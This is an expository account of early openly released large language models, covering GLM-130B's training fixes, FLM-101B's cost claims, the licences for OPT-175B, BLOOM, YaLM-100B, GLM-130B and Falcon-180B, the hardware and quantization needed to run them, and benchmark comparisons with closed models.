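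Before the final run, the team failed more than 30 times to train a model of about this size. FP16, the number format that had also caused problems for Meta and BigScience, was part of the problem. The A100 supported the safer bfloat16, but this format used about 15 per cent more memory in the team's tests. Older GPUs such as the V100 did not support it, and the team wanted people with older hardware to be able to run the model. The team therefore kept FP16 and looked for other ways to stop training from collapsing.

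One fix changed how the layers combine their results. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list of numbers that represents a token. In the arrangement used by GPT-3 and most later models, that list can grow very large by the time it reaches the last layers, too large for FP16 to handle reliably. A step known as normalisation can rescale the list to a standard size after every layer, but models built that way had also been unstable. The team used a recent variant, DeepNorm:

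output = normalise(α × input + layer(input)), where α = √(2N)

N is the number of layers. GLM-130B has 70, so α is about 11.8. The team also divided many of the layers' starting parameters by α. Each layer therefore changes the list only slightly at the start of training, and errors have less chance to build up from layer to layer. As training goes on, the parameters can grow and the layers can make larger changes.

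The other fix concerned the embedding layer, the table in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. The team noticed that training usually collapsed a few steps after the gradients (the corrections calculated for the parameters) suddenly jumped. The jump usually came from the embedding layer, whose gradients could be thousands of times larger than those of other layers early in training. Freezing the table would have prevented this, but the model needs to learn the numbers in it.

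The solution was to shrink this layer's gradients to a tenth. If e is a number in the table, the program replaces it with:

0.1 × e + 0.9 × (e treated as a constant)

The two parts add up to e, so the model's predictions stay the same. But when the software calculates how a change in e would affect the predictions, it ignores the constant part, so the result is a tenth of its usual size. The technique came from CogView, an earlier image model, and takes one line of code.

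The final run diverged only three times, all late in training, and shrinking the gradients further helped each time. The team had compared several kinds of normalisation and tested the embedding fix in separate experiments, so these two methods are better supported than most of the changes in Meta's logbook. BigScience had dealt with much the same problem with bfloat16 and its rescaling step before the first layer. The GLM-130B team criticised that step for making a model worse at new tasks.

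### The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US government announced that companies would need a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules applied to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was below the limit at 400 gigabytes per second.

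The controls could not have affected the training of CPM-2, PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan or GLM-130B, which had all been finished by then. Chinese organisations could still buy A100s when shortages delayed GLM-130B and cut PLUG's training short, so those shortages depended on who had processors and was willing to lend them.

The first version of the rules also did little to hinder FLM-101B, which BAAI and its partners trained on 192 A800s in 2023. Li, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FLM-101B*, give the A800's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second, the same as the A100's. They reached 165 trillion with the full-sized model, compared with 135 trillion for GLM-130B when repeated calculations are included. Newer software and GPUs with twice the memory probably explain the improvement. The A800's slower links were evidently not much of an obstacle at this scale, though they would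 matter more for a larger model split into more pieces.

In October 2023 the US extended its export controls to Nvidia's A800. FLM-101B was already public, and Inspur released Yuan 2.0-102B the following month. The rules restricted new exports but not the use of chips already in China, so for these projects they mainly affected what developers could buy for their next model. PanGu-α's combination of Huawei chips and software also became more useful to China, which could no longer count on Nvidia.

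### Yuan 2.0 and a smaller successor

Yuan 2.0-102B had fewer than half as many parameters as Yuan 1.0. Inspur had offered Yuan 1.0 only through an API, but it let anyone download the weights of Yuan 2.0-102B.

*YUAN 2.0* (2023) reports that the earlier model, Yuan 1.0, wrote fluent Chinese but struggled with programming, arithmetic and formulas. Its developers blamed a lack of logical material in the training text. They also changed the attention step for Yuan 2.0. Neighbouring words tend to be closely related, so the model first mixes each token's numbers with those of nearby tokens, then compares tokens across the whole passage. The developers report that this was more accurate and faster than MEGA, an earlier design with a similar aim.

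### What FLM-101B's $100,000 paid for

Li and colleagues wrote that they had trained a model of 101 billion parameters for $100,000. Training took 21.54 days on 192 GPUs:

192 × 21.54 × 24 ≈ 99,000 GPU-hours

The budget therefore comes to about one dollar per GPU-hour. This is a believable price, since BigScience's organisers had valued time on Jean Zay at about 60 euro cents per GPU-hour, though a commercial cloud customer would probably have paid more. But at a dollar an hour the final run uses up the entire budget, leaving nothing for salaries, collecting text or preliminary experiments. To choose its settings, the team trained a very small model repeatedly, using about 1,200 GPU-hours each time. Ten of these runs would have added 12 per cent to the bill.

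At the same price per GPU-hour, GLM-130B's final run would have cost about $1.1 million, eleven times as much. The cheaper run did about a sixth of the computation and got nearly twice as much out of each GPU-hour.

The team saved computation by starting with a model of 16 billion parameters and enlarging it during training, first to 51 billion and then to 101 billion. At each change, the software added parameters to the saved weights so that the larger model kept what the smaller one had learned and initially gave exactly the same answers. For example, a program can add a new part to a network and multiply its output by zero, so that the part has no effect until training changes the multiplier.

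The table shows that most of the training happened at the smallest size. The score is the average of four English tests of knowledge and common sense. The team ran two of these tests on only a sample of the questions.

| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Days | Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 245.4 | 9.63 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 39.2 |
| 51 | 39.6 | 5.37 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 41.8 |
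| 101 | 26.5 | 6.54 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 44.4 |
| Total | 311.5 | 21.54 | 5.2 × 10^22 | |

Training 101 billion parameters on all 311.5 billion tokens would have taken 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so growing the model in stages cut the computation by nearly three quarters. Li and colleagues claim a smaller saving, 54.8 per cent of the training time, because they compare their run with one of 47.64 days. At the speed of their last stage, training on all the tokens would have taken about 77 days, so they seem to have had a shorter run in mind.

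The saving is real, but the full-sized model was trained on only 26.5 billion tokens. Its total compute was about a sixth of GPT-3's and well short of 10^23 FLOP, so FLM-101B is not a GPT-3-class model despite its size. The claim that it matched GPT-3 with one thirteenth of the compute depends on counting only the English half of FLM-101B's training and on using a higher estimate for GPT-3 than OpenAI's own figure.

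On all the questions in the four tests, FLM-101B averaged 43.9, below GLM-130B's 48.1. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 49.7 and, by Li and colleagues' estimate, took slightly less compute to train than FLM-101B. Training a small model on more text would therefore have been a better way to get a strong English model for $100,000. The comparison is a little unfair to FLM-101B because nearly half its training was in Chinese. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, FLM-101B scored 28.3, not much better than guessing.

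Li and colleagues objected that MMLU mostly measures whether a model has seen similar material. They trained the 16-billion-parameter version further on exam questions, and its score rose from 27.0 to 44.5, higher than GLM-130B's. This result is a good reason to distrust small differences on such tests, but it does not show that FLM-101B was more capable than its score suggested.

The scores in the table rose at each stage, which the team took as evidence that growth works. But the model had also received more training by each later stage. The team could have used the compute for the last two stages to train the 16-billion-parameter version on more than twice as much text. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the extra parameters helped.

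The team also wrote tests that a model could not pass from memory. In one, it replaced the answer labels in four standard tasks, such as "entailment", with random strings, and the model had to work out from examples what each string meant. FLM-101B averaged 46.8, GPT-3 47.6 and GLM-130B 48.2, and the team called its model's performance comparable to GPT-3's. But each task has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50, and all three models failed the test. Two other sets, which involved following simple rules and spotting patterns in strings of letters, were more informative, with scores well above zero. FLM-101B beat GLM-130B on both but trailed GPT-3 by 10 points on the rules and 5 on the patterns.

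## What outsiders received and what it took to run it

To run its own tests on GLM-130B or FLM-101B, a research group needed the weights, permission to use them, and enough GPU memory to load them. Developers gave permission on very different terms, and few groups owned enough memory. The table compares one dense model from each of the five countries where developers released any.

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM | YaLM-100B | GLM-130B | Falcon-180B |
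|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | Only code for running the model | Mainly code for evaluating the model | No |
| Training data | No, though much of it came from public collections | 223 of 498 datasets directly, the rest on application | No | No, though the English half came from the Pile | An extract from the web text |
| Logs or intermediate checkpoints | 114-page logbook | Logs and checkpoints | Charts | Logs and notes | No |
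| Who could get the weights | Approved researchers | Anyone | Anyone | Approved applicants | Anyone who logged in and accepted the terms |
| Permitted uses | Non-commercial research | Any use outside a list of 13 | Any | Non-commercial research | Most commercial uses, but not shared hosting |

None of the five developers gave outsiders everything needed to retrain its model. BigScience came closest. It also shared BLOOM's optimiser states, the running averages that training software needs to continue a run, so another laboratory with enough GPUs could have continued the training. But the model's licence (BigScience, 2022) does not cover the training text, much of which belonged to other people.

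The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, which developed Falcon-180B, gave outsiders the least. Software licences often distinguish "source", the form in which a programmer would make changes, from "object", the form a machine produces from it. The *Falcon 180B TII License Version 1.0* (2023) classes training datasets as source and a trained model as object, and describes Falcon-180B as available "in Object form only". Outsiders therefore received no source by TII's own definition, although Penedo and colleagues had separately published 600 billion tokens of the RefinedWeb dataset, about an eighth of its total.

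### Licences for researchers only

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allowed approved applicants to use the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". Meta also banned using it for military purposes, nuclear technology, biometric processing and surveillance, "including any research or development relating to surveillance". A sociologist who used the model to test how well police could monitor social media might therefore have broken the terms. The bans also covered the model's output, so a company could not avoid them by having a university run OPT-175B for it.

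Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice. Researchers still legally depended on a company's permission, as they had with GPT-3, but they were much safer in practice because Meta could not change or delete their copies.

It is unclear whether an approved researcher could pass on the weights of OPT-175B. Meta's terms include a right to distribute the software and specify which notices must go with each copy, but they make the licence personal and forbid sublicensing. Cottier (2022), in *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, could not determine whether this was allowed, and was 60 per cent confident that nobody had already put the weights online. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, released an API that let people use the model without the weights.

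The same licence covered the smaller OPT models, which Meta let anyone download. Hugging Face at first labelled the 30-billion-parameter version with the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and corrected the label after a user asked about it in the forum thread *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

*The GLM-130B License*, by the GLM-130B Model Team, repeats Meta's phrase about non-commercial research word for word. It bans commercial, military and illegal uses, along with "any act that may undermine China's national security and national unity". Chinese law governs the licence, and a district court in Beijing would hear any dispute. Someone abroad studying what the model wrote about Taiwan, for example, would have had no good way of knowing whether this broke the terms. The project's code was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so the restrictions applied only to the weights.

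### Whether GLM-130B required an application

Sources disagree on whether access to GLM-130B required approval. In its paper, Tsinghua KEG calls the weights "publicly accessible", and in its code repository it tells readers to download them "from here", with no mention of approval. In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier writes in one passage that GLM-130B required approval and in a later one that anyone could download it.

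The evidence that users had to apply for the model is stronger. Ding and Xiao tried to get it and had to describe themselves and their plans. Yuxiao Dong, one of the project's two leaders, reported requests from more than 1,000 research institutions in 60 countries to download and use it between August 2022 and March 2023. Dong's *ChatGLM* (2023) lists dozens of them, including Google, Stanford, Huawei and Alibaba. The team would not have known who its users were from a plain download link. Most likely, the link in the repository led to a form, and "publicly accessible" meant that anyone could apply.

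### Licences that allowed commercial use

Yandex released YaLM-100B under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses and lets people sell what they build. Khrushchev and colleagues described the model as free for developers and researchers worldwide to use. Apache 2.0 was the only one of the five licences that programmers would ordinarily have called open source.

BigScience started from the same text. It granted a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright licence, as Apache 2.0 does, and added 13 forbidden uses. Some of these, such as harassment or harming children, are uncontroversial. Others rule out ordinary work:

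- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results
- fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights
- predicting whether a person will commit a crime
- publishing text without making clear that a machine wrote it

Anyone who shared BLOOM, or a model derived from it, had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. BigScience also counted a model trained to imitate BLOOM's output as a derivative, even if its developer never used BLOOM's weights.

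BigScience asked for comments on BLOOM's license terms in a public discussion, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. There, yjernite wrote that the terms came out of several conversations about how to combine openness with responsibility. One user raised "a serious concern" about the rule on labelling text. Read literally, the rule applies "in any context", so someone who used BLOOM to polish two sentences of an email would have to tell the recipient.

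The Technology Innovation Institute also allowed commercial use, and its *Falcon-180B* page calls the licence "permissive", which is only partly right. A start-up could build Falcon-180B into a product, sell it, and run the model on its own or rented servers. But nobody could offer "shared instances or managed services" through an API without a separate agreement. A hosting company could rent a server to one customer to run Falcon-180B, but it needed that agreement to run the model itself and charge many customers to send it text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms this reading.

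TII based its Falcon-180B licence on Apache 2.0, but removed "no-charge, royalty-free" from the main grant and promised free use only to those who were not hosting the model for others. This left TII free to charge hosting companies. It also affected small users, who could rarely afford a server big enough for the model. The obvious solution was to share one, but the licence let TII decide who could offer shared access.

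Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) suggests that the clause protected Amazon, which had rented TII the GPUs for training and then offered the model through its own cloud. This is speculative because their terms were not public, and TII may simply have wanted a share of the revenue. Others have since used similar clauses. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a 2026 model from the organisation that now publishes GLM-130B. Its licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition for businesses that sell access to the model.

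The Technology Innovation Institute (TII)'s *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) bans only four things: breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors and other living beings, spreading false information to hurt people, and harassment. BigScience's list of thirteen restrictions includes the same bans, except that the one on exploitation and harm mentions only minors. TII could change its policy later, and told users to check the web page for updates. BigScience's restrictions were fixed in the licence itself, so a company planning a product might reasonably have preferred them even though there were more of them.

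### The dispute over the word "open"

*GPT-Free* described OPT-175B as open source in its headline and reported "nearly unfettered access", but Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved. Connor Leahy objected that, because of this restriction, the model "falls short of truly open". Meta AI defended the terms as a way "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Meta's argument was reasonable in May 2022, when no other dense model of this size was available. The vetting probably prevented more misuse than the ban on commercial use, since people who produce propaganda or harass others often don't do it for money. But within three months anyone could download YaLM-100B or BLOOM, including people Meta had turned away. After that, the vetting could prevent very little misuse, but it still shut out researchers without an institution.

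BigScience wanted to discourage harmful uses of its model without vetting who could use it. The preamble to its licence lists racial discrimination and the handling of sensitive information as examples of potential problems. BigScience says it does not want to impose its values on users, but feels obliged to take "tangible steps" against inappropriate uses. It also based some of the restrictions on the model's known limitations. The ban on medical advice, for example, makes sense for a model that often produces confident-sounding falsehoods.

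BLOOM's use restrictions were hard to enforce. OpenAI could read what its customers sent to GPT-3 and cut them off, but BigScience could not see what people did with BLOOM on their own machines. It reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do so once someone had downloaded the model. Even companies that run their own services have disclosed little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their rules. The users most likely to obey BLOOM's restrictions were companies and hospitals with lawyers, but misuse by these users was not the main concern.

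Open-source advocates also object on principle. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the standard definition of open-source software, which does not allow a licence to discriminate against groups of people or fields of work. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI applied this test to a later Meta model and accused the company of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The licences of OPT-175B, GLM-130B, BLOOM and Falcon-180B also fail the test, but YaLM-100B's licence passes.

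Open Future treats restrictions on harmful uses as a serious attempt to manage risk, and finds restrictions on competitors much harder to defend. This useful distinction favors BLOOM, which restricts only harmful uses, over Falcon-180B, which has both kinds of restriction.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) completed a separate definition for AI, partly to combat what *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* calls "openwashing". The definition requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. Volunteers tested drafts on 13 systems. OSI concluded that BLOOM would pass if BigScience changed the licence, and gave the same verdict on "Falcon" without specifying a version. That verdict does not fit Falcon-40B, which already had an Apache 2.0 licence. It fits Falcon-180B better, but TII never released the training code, which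 the volunteers had voted to require. Most volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the documents they needed, so the verdict on Falcon deserves little weight.

The most heated argument was about training data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) decided that a developer must describe the data in detail but need not publish it. Requiring publication would have excluded systems such as EleutherAI's Pythia, whose training data was under legal challenge in the United States. Critics could fairly reply that nobody can fully study a model without seeing its training data. Even BigScience, a project committed to openness, could not release all of the text used to train BLOOM, which shows why OSI did not require publication.

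### Fitting the weights into memory

People with permission to use a model also needed a machine that could hold it. A GPU works quickly only on numbers in its own memory, so the weights should fit into the combined memory of the GPUs that run the model. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, OPT-175B's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, the same as GPT-3's. They take up 175 gigabytes at 8 bits each and 87.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The table gives these sizes in gigabytes for all five models.

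| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM-100B | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| GLM-130B | 260 | 130 | 65 |
| OPT-175B | 350 | 175 | 87.5 |
| BLOOM | 352 | 176 | 88 |
| Falcon-180B | 360 | 180 | 90 |

Published file sizes agree with these figures once converted to the same units. BigScience listed BLOOM at 329 gigabytes, but evidently counted in units of 2^30 bytes, which are 7 per cent larger than ordinary gigabytes.

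Meta's software could run OPT-175B on 16 V100 GPUs, which have 512 gigabytes of memory in total if each is the 32-gigabyte version. Eight would have had only 256. GLM-130B's weights take up 260 gigabytes, and its developers intended them to fit on a server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s, which have 320 gigabytes in total. A server with eight 32-gigabyte V100s is 4 gigabytes short, so Tsinghua KEG lists it as needing either compressed weights or software that keeps some of the weights outside the GPUs.

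The model also needs room to work. For every token in a passage, a model like OPT-175B keeps two lists of 12,288 numbers in each of its 96 layers, so that it does not have to process the whole passage again for each new token. At two bytes per number:

2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 megabytes per token

The attention keys and values for a full passage of 2,048 tokens take up almost 10 gigabytes, so a server that handles 20 passages at once needs over half as much memory for them as for the weights. TII reduced this in Falcon-180B by having groups of attention heads share keys and values. A full passage then needs only about a third of a gigabyte, based on the dimensions on the model page. TII still recommended at least 400 gigabytes of memory, or about eight 80-gigabyte A100s. In 2022 and 2023, most individuals and many university departments could not come close to affording such a server.

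### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its weights. The simplest method works on a small group of weights at a time:

1. Find the largest weight in the group, ignoring minus signs.
2. Divide the range from zero to that weight into equal steps. With 4 bits there are 16 possible codes, enough for whole numbers from −7 to 7.
3. Replace each weight with the nearest whole number of steps, and store the size of the step once for the whole group.
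4. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the step size to recover an approximate weight.

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.08 and 0.21. The step is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10, the stored codes are 7, −3, 1 and 2, and the recovered weights are 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. The last three are slightly wrong, but a model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up thousands of the products at a time, so many of the errors cancel out.

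The method fails when one weight is much larger than the rest. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit step would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. With 8 bits, which allow 127 steps in each direction, those three would be restored as about −0.33, 0.06 and 0.22, which is tolerable. Outliers are therefore much more damaging at 4 bits than at 8.

The step sizes also take up some space. The 4-bit Falcon-180B on Ollama's *falcon* page is 101 gigabytes, rather than the 90 in the table above, because its format stores a 16-bit step size for every 32 weights. That adds half a bit per weight, and 180 billion × 4.5 bits comes to 101 gigabytes.

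Tsinghua KEG rounded GLM-130B's weights to 4 bits without further training and kept the rest of the calculation at 16 bits. The model's score fell by 0.74 per cent on LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word, and rose by 0.05 per cent on the MMLU exam questions. The rise is small enough to put down to chance, but together the results suggest that rounding did little harm. The weights then took up 65 gigabytes, so a model of GPT-3's class could run on consumer gaming cards, either four RTX 3090s with 24 gigabytes of memory each or eight older RTX 2080 Tis with 11 each.

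GLM-130B's developers credited its unusual training for making 4-bit storage possible. In two parts of each layer, its weights had a narrower spread than BLOOM's and fewer of the outliers that widen the gaps between storable values. Dong attributed these differences to training the model to fill in blanks in text. The two models also differed in their training text, number format and normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Other researchers soon stored OPT-175B and BLOOM in 4 bits too, so 4-bit storage did not depend on GLM-130B's training.

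### Research that needed the weights

The weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM let outsiders inspect and alter a large model's internals, which OpenAI's API had not allowed. Some of the most useful results were ways to make such models cheaper to run.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used the OPT models to find out why 8-bit arithmetic failed in large models. They traced the failure to outliers, which occurred more in the lists of numbers passed between layers than in the weights. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, a few positions in those lists held values up to 20 times as large as the others in every layer, and the model's predictions depended on them. The researchers' method handles those positions at 16 bits and does the other 99.9 per cent of the multiplication at 8 bits. With it, OPT-175B and BLOOM ran on eight RTX 3090s with no measurable loss of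 accuracy.

In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) improved how weights are rounded. Their method rounds a layer's weights a few at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to compensate for the error. It uses a small sample of text to determine which errors matter. Compressing a model of 175 billion parameters took about four hours on one GPU. At 3 bits per weight, OPT-175B shrank to about 66 gigabytes and ran on a single 80-gigabyte A100 instead of at least five.

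*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for running BLOOM across volunteers' computers, each of which holds a few of the model's 70 layers. A user's computer sends the numbers representing a passage to one volunteer's GPU, which applies its layers and passes the result to the next volunteer, until the last layer predicts the next token. At 8 bits per parameter, each layer takes about 2.5 gigabytes, so eight or nine volunteers with a 24-gigabyte card each can hold the whole model. The system produced about one token per second, which is slow for long documents but fast enough for a conversation. Volunteers' computers process one another's text, so the system is unsuitable for anything confidential.

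*Petals* also depended on BLOOM's licence, which expressly allows people to host the model for others. Under Meta's terms, every volunteer would have needed their own licence.

The researchers who applied for access to OPT-175B had much more varied plans. Meta AI listed protein design, theorem proving, online content moderation and translation for languages with little text. These were only proposed uses, though, and an applicant who received the 350 gigabytes of weights may never have found a machine to run them on.

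### How many people could run one, and for how much

Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could set up and run a model like GPT-3 themselves. His central estimate for BLOOM was 5,000 people, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 45,000. He based the lower bound on the 73 infrastructure engineers he had counted in his case studies, and calculated the upper bound by multiplying BLOOM's 15,000 downloads in a recent month by the three months since its release.

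Cottier's central estimate, that 5,000 people could run BLOOM, depends on how hard the task was. He assumed it required a computer science graduate in the top one per cent who had taken one course on language models and had three months to spend on it. He had lowered an earlier estimate after someone at an AI laboratory objected. He later acknowledged in a comment that running BLOOM might be "basically plug-and-play" on the right rented server, though he had not tried it. The true number was therefore probably well above 5,000. He guessed that only 10 to 1,000 people would ever run the model themselves and that most would use an API. Hugging Face already offered BLOOM through a web page that required only an email address.

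His estimate for access to OPT-175B also looks low. He expected about 1,000 people to qualify in the first year, but Meta approved 668 organisations in less than three months, and many of them must have had several interested researchers.

Cottier found a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s for $10 an hour, or $240 a day. He calculated that BLOOM could produce 200 million tokens a day on it, about 150 million English words. OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-3, so the same output would have cost $4,000.

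The comparison favors BLOOM in two ways. The price was available only with a commitment of at least three months, so the smallest possible bill was nearly $22,000. Also, $240 bought 12 million tokens, or 9 million words, on OpenAI's API. Anyone who needed less than that per day would have paid less for GPT-3, without having to set up a server.

Eight A100s can produce 150 million words a day only by writing at least 50 texts at once. To add one token to a text, the GPUs must read all 352 gigabytes of weights from memory. Together they can read about 16 terabytes per second, so a single text can grow by at most 45 tokens per second, or about 3 million words a day. When the GPUs write many texts at once, each reading of the weights adds a token to all of them. A company with thousands of customers could keep a server that busy, but a research group rarely could.

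Cottier also estimated the cost of much larger uses. Generating as much text as 1 per cent of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 in computing with BLOOM, compared with $1.9 million through OpenAI's API, plus $250,000 for staff. Helping a million programmers with a model of GPT-3's size would cost about $2 million a year. He estimated that the largest worthwhile deployment would cost a fifth as much as developing such a model, and concluded that efforts to limit the spread of the technology should focus on who could train models.

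In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, he withdrew part of this. He now thought that developers of the most commercially successful models used far more computing to serve users than to train the models. He kept his conclusion about where to intervene. The revised view mattered more for companies than for researchers. The released weights saved a would-be competitor of OpenAI the cost of training, but if its product succeeded, serving users would cost it more than training would have.

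## How the released models compared with closed ones

Meta called OPT-175B "comparable to GPT-3", and the Tsinghua group claimed that GLM-130B was better than GPT-3. Both claims are fairly accurate for the 2020 version of GPT-3. But by the time outsiders received the weights of these models, OpenAI had improved its models and Google had trained a much larger one.

### The developers' own tests

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks, following OpenAI's prompts and methods as closely as they could. With no examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks, did better on one, and gave erratic results on three. They report that it did worse on three tasks but name only two, ARC Challenge (hard school science questions) and MultiRC (a reading test). Two is probably right, because it brings the total to 16.

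The erratic tasks had only 56, 104 and 277 questions, so on the smallest, a single answer moved the score by almost two points. The gap on MultiRC may not be real either. When Meta's team put the same questions to GPT-3 through the API, they could not reproduce OpenAI's score, which suggests the two companies had set up the test differently. The team's averages exclude MultiRC and the task that OPT won.

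OPT-175B compared somewhat less well with GPT-3 when the prompt contained examples, and learning from such examples was the skill that had made GPT-3 famous. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that OPT "lags behind" and in another that the models perform similarly. Ben Cottier put OPT-175B about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average over 14 tasks, which was exactly his limit for calling two models equally good, though he admitted that the limit was somewhat arbitrary. In January 2023 he added that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely to be significantly worse than GPT-3 overall.

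The Tsinghua KEG group's main evidence came from the MMLU exam questions, which cover 57 subjects. With five examples in the prompt, GLM-130B answered 44.8 per cent correctly, compared with 43.9 for GPT-3 and about 32 for BLOOM. Guessing would score 25. Tsinghua KEG took GPT-3's score from the test's creators and ran its own test of BLOOM with the prompts it had used for GLM-130B. The group could not test OPT-175B because Meta had not approved its application for access after several months.

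Unlike GPT-3, GLM-130B was also trained on text that included instructions, which probably helped it with unfamiliar tasks. On BIG-bench-lite, a collection of 24 varied tasks, it scored 13.3 without examples, compared with 4.4 for GPT-3. With three examples, the gap narrowed to 15.1 against 13.2. GLM-130B's record score on LAMBADA, the last-word test, depended on reading text in both directions. When the group restricted it to reading forwards, as GPT-3 does, it did about as well as GPT-3.

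### Stanford's comparison

Developers who test their own models choose the tasks and prompts, and often copy their rivals' scores from other papers. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) instead ran 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tests. Their benchmark, HELM, covered OPT-175B, BLOOM, GLM-130B and YaLM-100B. Yandex had apparently published no scores for YaLM-100B before.

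HELM has 16 core tests, all in English, which include answering questions, summarising news and detecting toxic comments. The researchers gave every model the same five examples, where they fitted in its input, and ran each test with three different sets of examples. Besides accuracy, they measured properties such as whether a model still answered correctly when the question contained typing errors. They spent about $38,000 on commercial APIs and used 19,500 GPU-hours to run the open models.

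"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" ranked the models by win rate, the percentage of head-to-head comparisons over all tests in which a model was more accurate than its opponent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, came first with a win rate of more than 90 per cent. The 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia came second, and a model from Anthropic with only 52 billion parameters came third.

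OPT-175B was the most accurate of the open models overall. OPT-175B, GLM-130B, BLOOM and the original GPT-3 were among the ten models with win rates above 55 per cent, though BLOOM was near the bottom of that group. YaLM-100B had a win rate below 25 per cent, and Liang and colleagues suggest that this was because Yandex had trained it largely on Russian. Tests in English also put BLOOM and GLM-130B at some disadvantage, since English made up less than a third of BLOOM's training text and about half of GLM-130B's.

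Almazrouei and colleagues, who developed Falcon, later compared the older models on six tests with identical prompts. OPT-175B again matched GPT-3, while BLOOM scored below the other models of its size. This is useful support for Meta's claim because the Falcon developers had no stake in OPT's reputation. Cottier's harsher assessment may still be right about practical work, which such short tests measure poorly.

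Liang and colleagues found that the best closed model beat the best open one on all 16 core tests, usually by no more than five points. The gap was wider on tests of knowledge, including MMLU, and on finding relevant passages for a search query. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0 per cent and no other model scored more than 36.2. In school mathematics, OpenAI's best two models scored 52.1 and 35.0 per cent, and no other model scored above 16.

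OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their best models further to follow instructions and give answers that people preferred, a method called instruction tuning. It let Anthropic's model perform about as well as one ten times its size, so size does not explain the gap between the closed and released models. OPT-175B, BLOOM and YaLM-100B copied an older kind of product and had no such training when they came out. HELM probably understates the gap as well, because it could not get access to Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher.

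The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. On HellaSwag, the story-ending test, OPT-175B scored 79.1 per cent when they presented each ending separately and compared the probabilities. When they listed all four endings as in an exam, it scored 30.2, barely better than guessing. On another test, OpenBookQA, the same change reversed a ranking:

| How the researchers asked | OPT-175B | Anthropic's 52B model |
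|---|---|---|
| Each answer separately, adjusted for how common its wording is | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| All answers listed together | 30.9 | 69.6 |

GLM-130B scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-3, but the two scores came from different laboratories, and no single format is fair to both models. The gap is much too small to show which model was better. Two years later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that scores from different sources were still hard to compare.

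### Too many parameters for the text

Imitating GPT-3 had meanwhile become a questionable goal. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues) showed that GPT-3 and most of its successors were too large for the amount of text their developers had trained them on.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, so they still trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

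Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed the training compute and varied the size. A very small model did badly because it could not store enough, and a very large one did badly because the compute ran out after too little text. The best size was in between, and they repeated this for nine budgets to see how it moved. They also fitted a formula to the results:

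L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. Once the second term is small, adding parameters barely lowers the loss, and the compute is better used to train on more text.

Hoffmann and colleagues' methods all gave nearly the same result, that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. They attributed Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice partly to the learning rate, which normally falls during training. Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, while Hoffmann's group matched the schedule to the length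 of each run.

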